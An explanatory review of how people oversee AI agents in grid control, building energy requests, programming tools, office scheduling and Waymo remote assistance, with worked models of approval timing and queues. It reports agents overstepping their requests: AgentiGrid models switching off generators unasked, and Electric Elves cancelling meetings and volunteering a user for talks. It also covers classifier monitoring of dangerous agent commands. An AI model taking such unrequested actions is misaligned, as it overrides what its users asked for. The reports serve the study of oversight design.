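GridOptions works the evening before, but some overloads develop within minutes. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype assistant for such cases, built at the Vienna company enliteAI. Its control agent was trained on a simulated grid with 118 substations, where it received a higher reward for keeping line overloads low.

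When monitoring software predicts an overload, the agent searches for actions that would relieve it and presents a ranked list of the best ones. The operator tests an action in a simulator to see its likely effect on the grid, and can then confirm it or try another. The software carries out the confirmed action. The list is ready in less than three seconds, so the operator can spend nearly all the available time checking it.

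The same agent can also plan a day ahead, with a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly it favors switching over redispatch. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested it on about 245 simulated days with congestion. The table shows each value as a percentage of the highest value in its column.

| Preference for switching | Remaining overload | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action at all | 100 | 0 | 0 |
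| 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 2.8 | 95.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 56.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 84.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 5.20 | 100 | 0 |

A mixture of the two remedies worked best, but the setting is hard to interpret. Raising it from 0 to 0.25 changes little, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 removes most of the redispatch. Operators would learn more from seeing the resulting plans side by side than from the setting's value.

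The researchers also tested how plans that used only switching would perform if the wind differed from the forecast. They changed all wind output by 10 per cent, up or down, and then moved wind power from one half of the grid to the other. In more than three-quarters of cases, the plans still reduced the overload, but a small share made it much worse than doing nothing. An operator who tests an action only against the forecast used to rank it won't find this weakness, so the simulator should also try other forecasts. Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering such a check for the assistant. All their results come from simulated grids, without operators.

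### An agent that warns before it fails

An agent that usually copes alone can free the operator for other work, if it gives enough warning when it is likely to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 competition to develop such agents. Each agent controlled a simulated grid in 24 week-long scenarios, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. When an agent had low confidence in its actions, it could raise an alarm and name one of three areas as the source of the problem.

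The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout. An alarm less than 10 minutes ahead would leave the operator too little time to study the problem, and one more than an hour ahead would be too vague to help. For a valid alarm between those limits, the score was

alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − minutes of warning) / 25)²] × area factor

where the area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores it reports fit this version.) A warning 45 minutes ahead that names the wrong area earns 100 × 0.84 × 0.67, or about 56 points. A blackout without a valid alarm costs 200 points, and a week without a blackout earns 100. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total and the cost of running the grid the other 70.

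To stop agents from raising alarms constantly, the organisers gave each one an attention budget, which represented the operator's limited attention. The budget held at most three alarms and recovered at a rate of one and a half a day, so an agent that had used up its budget had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four. The individual scores imply that only one of these nine warnings named the right area. In most of the other failures, the warning came too late, often because the opponent had just disconnected an important line.

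The winner searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no way to clear the overload. The runner-up raised alarms more readily, and 10 per cent of the time it had less than one alarm left in its budget, compared with 1.5 per cent for the winner. In one scenario, it sent the last alarm its budget allowed 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count.

A better controller's failures can be harder to warn about. Marot and colleagues attached the same alarm rules to two simpler agents, neither of which completed any of 24 month-long scenarios. The rules gave a valid warning in 21 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 13 for one that tried to correct problems. The passive agent failed for obvious reasons, while the active one dealt with the easy problems and failed for reasons that were harder to foresee. An agent's record of warnings is therefore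 a poor measure of how well it runs a grid.

No person received any of the alarms. Each simulation continued to the blackout whether or not the agent had given a warning, so the results don't show whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice could have taken over and prevented the blackout.

### A dialogue about constraints

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a version of GridOptions in which operators can send a plan back with conditions. The researchers first held two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning aloud. The operators' decisions depended on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was, so the design has a different form of dialogue for each timeframe.

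After a sudden outage, the operator limits the search to one region and five minutes, and the software looks for a single plan to adopt immediately. With several hours left, the operator might notice that most of the good plans set one substation in the same way. The operator then builds the plan in stages, fixing that substation and asking for the best setting of a second, then fixing both and asking for a third. A day ahead, when weather forecasts disagree, the operator asks for plans for two forecasts and has the software test each plan against the other forecast. A list on the dashboard tracks these requests. Operators enter their conditions on the dashboard, whereas language-model tools for grid studies would let them use ordinary sentences.

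Suppose an operator rejects a plan because a switch at one substation is unreliable, and 10 of the 25 plans on the screen use that substation. A filter can hide those 10. A new search with the substation's configuration held fixed can also find plans that weren't among the original 25, but the operator has to wait for another calculation. That delay matters more after an outage than when planning the evening before. Koster and colleagues present a prototype of the screen but no test of it with operators.

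### What happens to a rejected recommendation

| Design | After a rejection | Does the software learn from it? |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | The operator picks another plan or none | No, but its developers revise the shortlist with operators |
| Ranked list | The operator tests another action or finds one independently | No, the agent learned only in simulation |
| Advance warning | The agent acts without proposing anything, so the operator can only ignore an alarm | No, each alarm costs the same whether or not it helps |
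| Dialogue | The objection becomes a condition for the next search | Not beyond the current search, as far as the design specifies |

If an operator rejects every action on the ranked list, the grid stays as it was. The agent has no record of the refusal, so it would probably propose much the same list again. In 2020, Marot and colleagues proposed an assistant that remembers, for example, that a line is under maintenance, because "nobody likes repeating requests".

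Leyli-abadi and colleagues list learning from the operator among the functions that GridOptions still lacks, so for now people have to give it new limits or plans themselves. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to collect such limits. The researchers showed operators possible grid configurations and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser themselves, so an objection from one operator could improve every later plan.

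As with thermostat overrides, the reason for a rejection matters because some objections are temporary. A constraint that protects an unreliable switch should end once a crew repairs the switch, while a rule against leaving a busbar with a single line should stay. Software that learned from rejections without the reasons might avoid whatever operators found unfamiliar, although GridOptions is partly meant to find plans they had not thought of.

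### What AI4REALNET has built and tested

The GridOptions evaluation and the design for a dialogue both received funding from AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official progress report on the EU's research website, CORDIS, covers the year to September 2025. By then, the project had built a shared screen that combines recommendations with information about the situation and measures of the software's performance. It had also extended simulators for all three fields and developed several agents. One of its methods lets people steer a search for better ways to divide airspace.

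The project had also planned how to evaluate this work, with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios. Some tests simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and others are meant to measure people's trust, workload and experience of using the software. The progress report describes these protocols but gives no results from people. The GridOptions evaluation reports results from eight operators. The two control-room sessions informed the dialogue's design but didn't measure how well it works.

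### A pilot with one participant

Evidence from operators can be even more limited. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested a tool called ACAT at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. ACAT's neural network recommends actions that would keep the grid within its limits if a piece of equipment failed.

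The researchers took many measurements, but from only one participant. A chest harness recorded heartbeats, because the intervals between them vary less when people work harder mentally. The researchers also measured how long the participant took to deal with each problem, how much they changed on the grid and how far the grid remained outside its limits. Questionnaires covered trust and workload, and an interview gathered the participant's opinions.

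A pilot like this can reveal a confusing screen or an impractical procedure, but it can't show how operators in general would perform. The paper presents the pilot mainly as a demonstration of the method. If one participant completes a task, the failure rate among similar operators could still be as high as 95 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If all eight participants complete it, as they did in the GridOptions evaluation (some with help), the upper limit is about 31 per cent. Those eight were TenneT's entire user group, so the uncertainty is about how operators at other grid companies would manage.

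## Language-model agents that ask engineers to confirm a plan

TenneT's operators choose from a table of plans on a dashboard. An engineer using a language-model agent can instead type a request in ordinary sentences. The agent is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that can run other programs. It picks a simulator or an optimiser to calculate power flows, fills in the inputs and summarises the output.

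Several systems from 2026 divide this work among agents. One interprets the request or draws up a plan, another runs the tools, and sometimes a third checks the result. A person can step in before the calculations start, while they run, or once there is a result to accept.

### One request through B2G-Agent

*B2G-Agent* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that carries requests between the operator of a local electricity network and the managers of large buildings connected to it. The requests need translating because the operator works with voltages and line loadings, while a building manager works with air conditioning and comfort. Either side can start an exchange, which has four messages: a request, an instruction in the recipient's terms, the recipient's answer, and a report to the sender on what that answer would do.

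In the paper's example, the operator asks a building manager to cut demand by 210 kilowatts from 4 to 6 p.m. An agent called the Translator looks up the technical terms in a reference collection and breaks the request into fields, such as location, amount and time. Each field gets one of four labels: "declared" if the sender supplied it, "mapped" if the Translator converted it from other terms, "to-be-simulated" or "needs-clarification". A person checking the fields can concentrate on the mapped ones, where a translation error is most likely.

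The Actor then works backwards from each missing value to the calculations that would supply it. To find out whether the cut would push a voltage outside its limits, it needs the load at each point of the network, so it first simulates the building's temperatures and energy use in one program, then the network in another.

Before the instruction goes out, the Reviewer checks it in two ways. A language model compares the draft with the original request, looking for mistakes such as a missing objective or an increase where the sender wanted a reduction. Conventional programs check the units, whether the simulations finished, and whether the results break any limit. Every check returns 0 for a pass, 0.5 for "uncertain" or 1 for a failure, and the Reviewer calculates a score for each of the two groups:

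risk = Σ (weight × result) / Σ weight

With four equally weighted checks and one uncertain result, the risk is 0.125. If the risk exceeds a preset threshold or any check fails, the draft goes back to the Translator or the Actor for correction.

The manager can confirm, correct or reject the instruction. In the example, the answer was an offer of a sustained reduction of 47.9 kilowatts and an average reduction of 189.7 kilowatts over the two hours. The operator then received simulation results showing a saving of 379.5 kilowatt-hours, or 90 per cent of the energy requested, with no voltage problems, overloaded lines or discomfort caused by the cut.

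The building could sustain less than a quarter of the requested reduction, which matters if the operator needs the full amount at a particular moment. The saving of 90 per cent can therefore make the plan look more successful than it was. The paper classes the task as congestion management, but there was no overload to relieve, since the busiest line was at only 42 per cent of its limit before the cut and 41 per cent after it. The simulation had shown that the plan was safe, but someone still had to judge whether it was needed.

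An operator who wants to investigate can open five views of the exchange: the messages, the structured fields, the Actor's tool calls, the Reviewer's decisions and the simulation results.

### How often B2G-Agent succeeded

Cui and colleagues generated 200 tasks and ran each one three times. A run counted as a success only if both translated messages were clear and complete, the final decision stayed within every physical limit, and scores for meaning and for achieving the objective passed set thresholds. B2G-Agent succeeded in 69 per cent of runs, compared with 38 per cent for a single agent with the same language model, reference collection and tools.

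Almost a third of the runs still failed. When judged only on whether they met every physical limit, 88 per cent of runs passed. In the runs used to test the Reviewer's power to send work back, removing that power lowered the success rate from 53 to 33 per cent.

The researchers compared the outputs with reference answers they had calculated separately. They report no trial with network operators or building managers and leave practical validation to future work. The results therefore can't show how many of the failures a manager would have caught before pressing "confirm".

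### Validating a plan or steering a search

B2G-Agent's recipient responds to a finished instruction. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) of the French transmission operator RTE instead propose that the engineer approve the plan before any calculation. When an engineer asks what would happen if a particular line failed, a planning agent lists the steps, such as loading the network, defining the failure, running the simulation and summarising any breached limits. Once the engineer has validated the list, other agents carry it out, summarise the results for the engineer and ask for validation again when the study enters a new round of actions.

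Picault and Goubet built the connection between the agents and RTE's simulator. It can export a study as a standalone script, so a colleague can rerun the calculation without the language model. It also shortens long results by filtering out limit violations it treats as unimportant, though the engineer can ask for the full data. In preliminary tests, an agent completed a multi-step failure analysis on standard test networks and on grids of realistic size. The paper gives no success rates, and studies with RTE's engineers are still to come.

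*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes AgentiGrid, in which an agent repeatedly changes a copy of a grid model, simulates it and uses the result to choose the next change. The engineer is "on the loop", supervising the agent without having to approve each round. The engineer can pause the search, add an instruction to the current goal or replace the goal without restarting the search.

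A journal records every round, including the agent's commands and stated reasoning, the cost, any broken limits and the engineer's active instruction. The final report contains a history of these instructions, so readers can see which changes of direction came from a person.

| | B2G-Agent | RTE's grid studies | AgentiGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's decision | Confirm, correct or reject an instruction | Validate the plan and each new round | Pause the search or change its goal |
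| Evidence on display | Fields, tool calls, review decisions, simulation results | Plan, summary of results, exportable script | Journal, charts, history of instructions |
| Tests | 200 generated tasks, 69% success | Preliminary, no success rate | 12 searches with mixed results |
| Operators in the tests | None reported | None yet | None reported |

The lack of evidence from operators is part of a wider pattern. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, identify inadequate human oversight of agents as a recurring gap in power systems, robotics and vehicles, high-performance computing and communication networks.

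### Mistakes that a simulator cannot catch

AgentiGrid also checks every command against the grid model before running it. It rejects invalid commands and sends the agent an error message. Konjicija and Peleš gave each of four language models three tasks on an invented 200-bus grid, and all the mistakes they found had passed this check.

One task was to reduce costs by adjusting the output of the generators, which were already running as cheaply as possible. Two models correctly reported finding no improvement. The other two switched generators off and cut the cost by 35 and 37 per cent. The software allowed this because switching off a generator is a valid command, but the engineer had not asked for it. The savings were possible because the grid had a lot of spare generating capacity running, which an engineer might have wanted to keep.

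Another task was to find the most critical lines by simulating the failure of one line at a time. All four models found the failure that would raise costs most. But two other failures left the grid with no workable solution, which is far more serious. Three models found only one of these, and the fourth found neither. Each simulation may have been correct, but the agents had not simulated enough failures.

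A solver can therefore confirm that a proposed action is physically possible, but a person has to judge whether it answers the question and whether the agent tested enough alternatives. An engineer reading AgentiGrid's journal could have noticed the generators being switched off and added an instruction to leave them on. The 12 searches used fixed goals, so they don't show whether engineers would do this in practice.

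### What programmers do with approval requests

Much of the data on how programmers use agents that ask for approval comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

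Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for individual actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but the difference could also arise because a plan covers many actions. A user with an independent 3 per cent chance of rejecting each action would reject at least one action in 39 per cent of 16-action tasks (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). People may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

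An experiment in the same post gives better evidence about repeated requests. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

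Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. This suggests a tired reviewer adds very little to a good automatic check.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, and the comparison doesn't count harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked. Even so, a detection rate of 5 per cent after 50 requests is a strong reason not to ask a grid engineer to approve every tool call.

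Experienced users seem to let the agent run without approvals more often, but also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of them, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. New users interrupted 5 per cent of the agent's turns, compared with about 9 per cent for experienced users. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information.

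Experienced users have thus moved from approving the agent's actions ("in the loop") towards monitoring it and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"), though the figures don't show whether they interrupted in time. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey of software practitioners, whose monitoring varied with the task's risk and their trust in the agent, but also with time and fatigue.

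### One approval or many

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of review with 248 people. An agent planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, and three of its plans were flawed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to edit the plan, check and correct each step, do both or do neither. The table shows the percentage of tasks that ended with a correct result.

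| What participants could do | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Alarm | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54 | 0 | 95 | 6 |
| Edit the plan | 47 | 10 | 75 | 3 |
| Check the steps | 53 | 0 | 89 | 23 |
| Both | 56 | 13 | 82 | 22 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but the individual tasks show which errors each kind of review can catch. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Only people who could edit the plan could fix this, and few did. The trip plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. That mistake appeared only during execution, where checking the steps helped.

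Editing also introduced errors. The alarm plan was already correct, and the success rate fell when people could change it. Reading a plan didn't reliably reveal its flaws either. Among participants who couldn't edit, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and the group. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the finding that participants trusted plausible plans is probably less dated.

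A compromise is to ask for a few approvals along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that chooses when to ask by minimising the expected time for checking and repeating work. In a simplified example, a task has 30 steps of 10 seconds, each with a 2 per cent chance of a mistake, and a check takes 20 seconds. After a mistake, the agent repeats everything from that step to the next check. For a stretch of k steps, the expected number to repeat is

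Σ (1 − 0.98ʲ), for j from 1 to k

Checking every step adds an average of 606 seconds to the task, a single check at the end adds 97, and two evenly spaced checks add 84.

In the researchers' experiment with 48 people, intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with one check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. The simplified calculation optimistically assumes that people notice every mistake when they check. In the three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a detailed record of an agent's actions. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their final accuracy.

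Neither a single approval nor approval of every step is clearly better. In the best-supported design, a person approves the plan and software checks routine steps. The agent asks the person again when new results could change the plan or when an action would have consequences outside the simulation. RTE's design comes close to this. In a grid study, an unwanted step on a copy of the network usually wastes only computing time, but a building manager who confirms a reduction has made a commitment.

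Engineers also need the right evidence for each approval. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who supervised programming agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence varied little across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An engineer reviewing AgentiGrid's list of critical lines could make the same mistake by rechecking the failures on the list and overlooking those that the agent never simulated. A useful approval screen would therefore show how many of the grid's 246 lines and transformers the agent had tested.

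## Agents that ask a person and wait for an answer

An engineer can usually leave a grid study waiting for approval until after lunch. Other agents need an answer within minutes or seconds, because people are waiting or because the agent has stopped a car in the road. Their designers have to decide how long the agent should wait and what it should do if nobody replies. The designers of an automated office assistant from 2000 and of Waymo's driverless taxis both faced this problem with systems in daily use.

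### An office assistant that cancelled the wrong meetings

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a group of software agents that ten people in a University of Southern California research group used from June to December 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give talks and ordered lunch. It tracked the user's location, partly by GPS, and sent questions to their workstation or a handheld device.

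Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but asking interrupted them, and colleagues might already be in the meeting room while Friday waited for the reply. The first version learned from users' past answers when to ask and what to do when it didn't ask. It had no limit on how long it waited for a reply, so people sometimes sat in a meeting room and heard nothing. The researchers then made Friday act on its own if no reply came within five minutes.

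This helped, but it also led to serious mistakes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples, and it volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

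The time limit was the same for every action the agent might take, even though a wrong cancellation disrupts everyone's day and a wrong guess that someone will be late wastes only a few minutes.

### How long to wait

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a planned sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the deadline. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the person, waits up to five minutes for a reply, then makes the decision itself. Under HDA, it asks, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, and makes the decision itself if there is still none.

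A simplified version of their model shows when the agent should take the decision back. Suppose the user answers at a constant rate of r per minute, so the chance of a reply in a short time dt is r·dt, however long the silence has lasted. The user's decision is worth h, and the agent's is worth a. After t minutes, waiting costs c(t) per minute. Waiting a little longer costs c(t)·dt and brings a gain of h − a with probability r·dt. If the cost of waiting keeps rising, the agent should take the decision back when

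c(t) = r(h − a)

With r = 0.2, h = 10, a = 6 and a waiting cost of 0.1t per minute, this gives 0.1t = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent should wait eight minutes. The user has an 80 per cent chance of answering in that time.

The same answer comes from the expected value of a plan to wait at most T minutes:

V(T) = a + ∫ e^(−rt) · [r(h − a) − c(t)] dt, for t from 0 to T

The term e^(−rt) is the chance that the user is still silent after t minutes. The part in square brackets is positive before minute eight and negative afterwards, so V is highest at T = 8.

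| Longest wait | Expected value, a = 6 | Expected value, a = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 6.0 | −20.0 |
| 5 minutes | 7.9 | −1.7 |
| 8 minutes | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 60 minutes | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The last column shows why the five-minute limit failed. Five minutes is close to ideal when the agent's own decision is nearly as good as the user's, but the agent should wait up to an hour when it might cancel an important meeting, so that its decision is worth −20 on average.

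The rule holds only if the agent knows both values, the values don't change during the wait, and asking has no drawback except the delay. The waiting cost per minute also has to rise. If it stayed at 0.5, the agent should wait indefinitely, and if it stayed at 1, the agent shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model. If costs don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has handed a decision to the user should leave it with the user.

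A constant answering rate is often unrealistic, because the longer a user stays silent, the more likely it is that they are away. If there is an even chance that the user has left and will never see the question, the agent should take the decision back after about three minutes instead of eight. Friday could use the user's location to adjust its estimate. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device and about two days when the question was whether to give a talk.

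### Buying more time

When replies take an hour on average, r is 1/60 per minute, and under the rule the agent decides after 40 seconds. A reply is unlikely to arrive that soon, so asking is of little use. Extending the deadline can help only if an answer is likely to come in the extra time.

Suppose the agent can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, with a penalty of 1 for the inconvenience. Waiting then carries no penalty until the new starting time, after which the penalty rises as before. A user at a workstation has a 95 per cent chance of answering within those 15 minutes, so postponing is worth 8.9, compared with 6 if the agent decides by itself. When 8.9 replaces a in the rule, the agent postpones after about two minutes, and the whole plan is worth 9.1 instead of 8.0.

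A user with a handheld device has only a 22 per cent chance of answering in the extra time, so postponing is worth 5.9, slightly less than an immediate decision by the agent. Scerri and colleagues likewise found in their own model that changing the deadline helped most when the chance of a reply was neither very high nor very low.

The agent also has to plan the whole sequence in advance. The agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times chose a step that caused little disruption each time, without accounting for the total disruption to the other people. A single long postponement would have annoyed them less.

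### How the office agents did afterwards

In the new version, each agent planned with a Markov decision process, a method that finds the best action in every situation by weighing what could happen next. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations, defined by factors such as the time, the user's location and any earlier postponements. The agent could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the planner avoided any step that might lead to a forbidden action.

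Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of four simple strategies, in arbitrary units.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
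| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. No real meeting would cause losses that large, so the table is more useful for ranking the strategies than for comparing their values. Asking was much better than deciding at once in three of the four cases, but no better when the meeting was large and the user was away.

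The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half those changes by themselves. They chose the speaker in five of seven auctions for a slot at the research meeting, and people settled the other two. According to the researchers, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version, though they sometimes asked a few minutes too early.

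The researchers evaluated their own system, were among its users, and had no comparison group. They also report side effects: some users felt they had less privacy, and some arrived a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later review of what went wrong, again lists privacy and office social norms among the project's lessons.

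### How a driverless taxi asks for advice

Waymo's cars send questions to people in remote centres. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car reaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones and sends a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The remote assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car's software has detected, and can replay the last few moments. The assistant can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a certain lane or, in the most complex cases, draw a path.

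Waymo's software treats a person's answer as advice and plans the car's movements itself. It keeps reassessing the scene while it waits, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of these situations before help arrives.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They respond to requests and don't watch particular cars. Waymo told the US senator Ed Markey in a letter that advice arrives within seconds on average and that the car can reject it, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

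Such quick answers make waiting worthwhile even when delays cause serious problems. If the average reply takes ten seconds, the reply rate r is 6 per minute, 30 times the rate for the office workers. But r depends on how many other cars are sending requests.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", although the bus was flashing red lights and had its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, and nobody crashed.

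The software was still in control in Waymo's sense because it could have rejected the advice. But after stopping correctly, it drove on when a person gave the wrong answer. Being able to reject advice protects passengers and pedestrians only if the software has good enough evidence to detect that the advice is wrong.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained the assistant's answer. The question's wording may have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active. A "No" could refer to either part, or could come from someone who couldn't see the lights. Separate questions and a "can't tell" button would remove that ambiguity. Fatigue is another possibility, since people who approve many requests from programming agents become less likely to spot a dangerous one, but the report contains no evidence of it.

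In the waiting-time model, h has to include the assistant's mistakes. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth −1,000 because it puts a child in danger. If the assistant is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the average answer is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so a car that can safely stay where it is should not act on that answer alone. Software could follow a "Yes" immediately but require a second opinion before accepting a "No" that conflicts with the car's cameras.

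Since October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating other cases in which Waymo cars passed school buses. That December, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The car in Austin passed the bus a month after the recall. The agency opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A software update may reduce how often cars ask a person for help, but the person can still answer wrongly.

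### When a whole city's traffic lights go out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers must, but sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But requests for confirmation surged, a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. According to a company director quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped well at first, but the problem grew as the power cut continued into the evening.

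Estimates of the disruption are incomplete. Local News Matters says over 1,500 of the cars stopped working. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. San Francisco cited three events that directly affected the fire department in its filing to the regulator.

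The backlog also affected Waymo's phone line for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

### The arithmetic of a shared queue

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each send 0.5 questions an hour and each question takes a remote assistant one minute. That makes 500 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 8 assistants busy (500/60). If each car sends 6 questions an hour instead, there are 6,000 minutes of work an hour, enough for 100 assistants.

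Even on an ordinary day, a company needs more assistants than average demand requires. If questions arrive at random and vary in length, averaging one minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 70 seconds with nine assistants and 3 seconds with twelve. Those few spare assistants are enough when the cars' problems are unrelated, as they usually are, but not in a power cut, when all the cars have the same problem at once.

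Suppose that 70 assistants are on duty when each moving car starts sending 6 questions an hour. A car stops when it asks a question and sends no more until it gets an answer. The assistants can answer 70 questions a minute, which is as many as 700 moving cars send, so the fleet settles with 700 cars moving and 300 stopped. Assistants are helping 70 of the stopped cars, and the other 230 queue for about 3.3 minutes each. If the chaotic streets make each question take two minutes instead of one, only 350 cars keep moving. Of the 650 stopped cars, 580 are queuing, and each waits almost 17 minutes, about five times as long as before.

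These figures can't be used to reconstruct the events in San Francisco, because Waymo's 70 assistants serve cars in several cities and include the team that handles crashes. Anyone outside the company would also need to know how often the cars ask for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent letters to seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla. Markey (2026) later wrote to NHTSA that the companies he had questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Regulators would need the peak rate as well as the average, because a fleet that has had enough staff for months can still have too few on a single evening.

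Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate because Waymo's programmers wrote the rule that made the cars ask for confirmation. The company says it introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller.

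Hiring enough staff for the busiest evening would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. In a regional power cut, it can now send a message to the whole fleet so that cars at dark junctions "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a Waymo director quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One decision replaces thousands of answers, but a mistake in it would affect every car at once.

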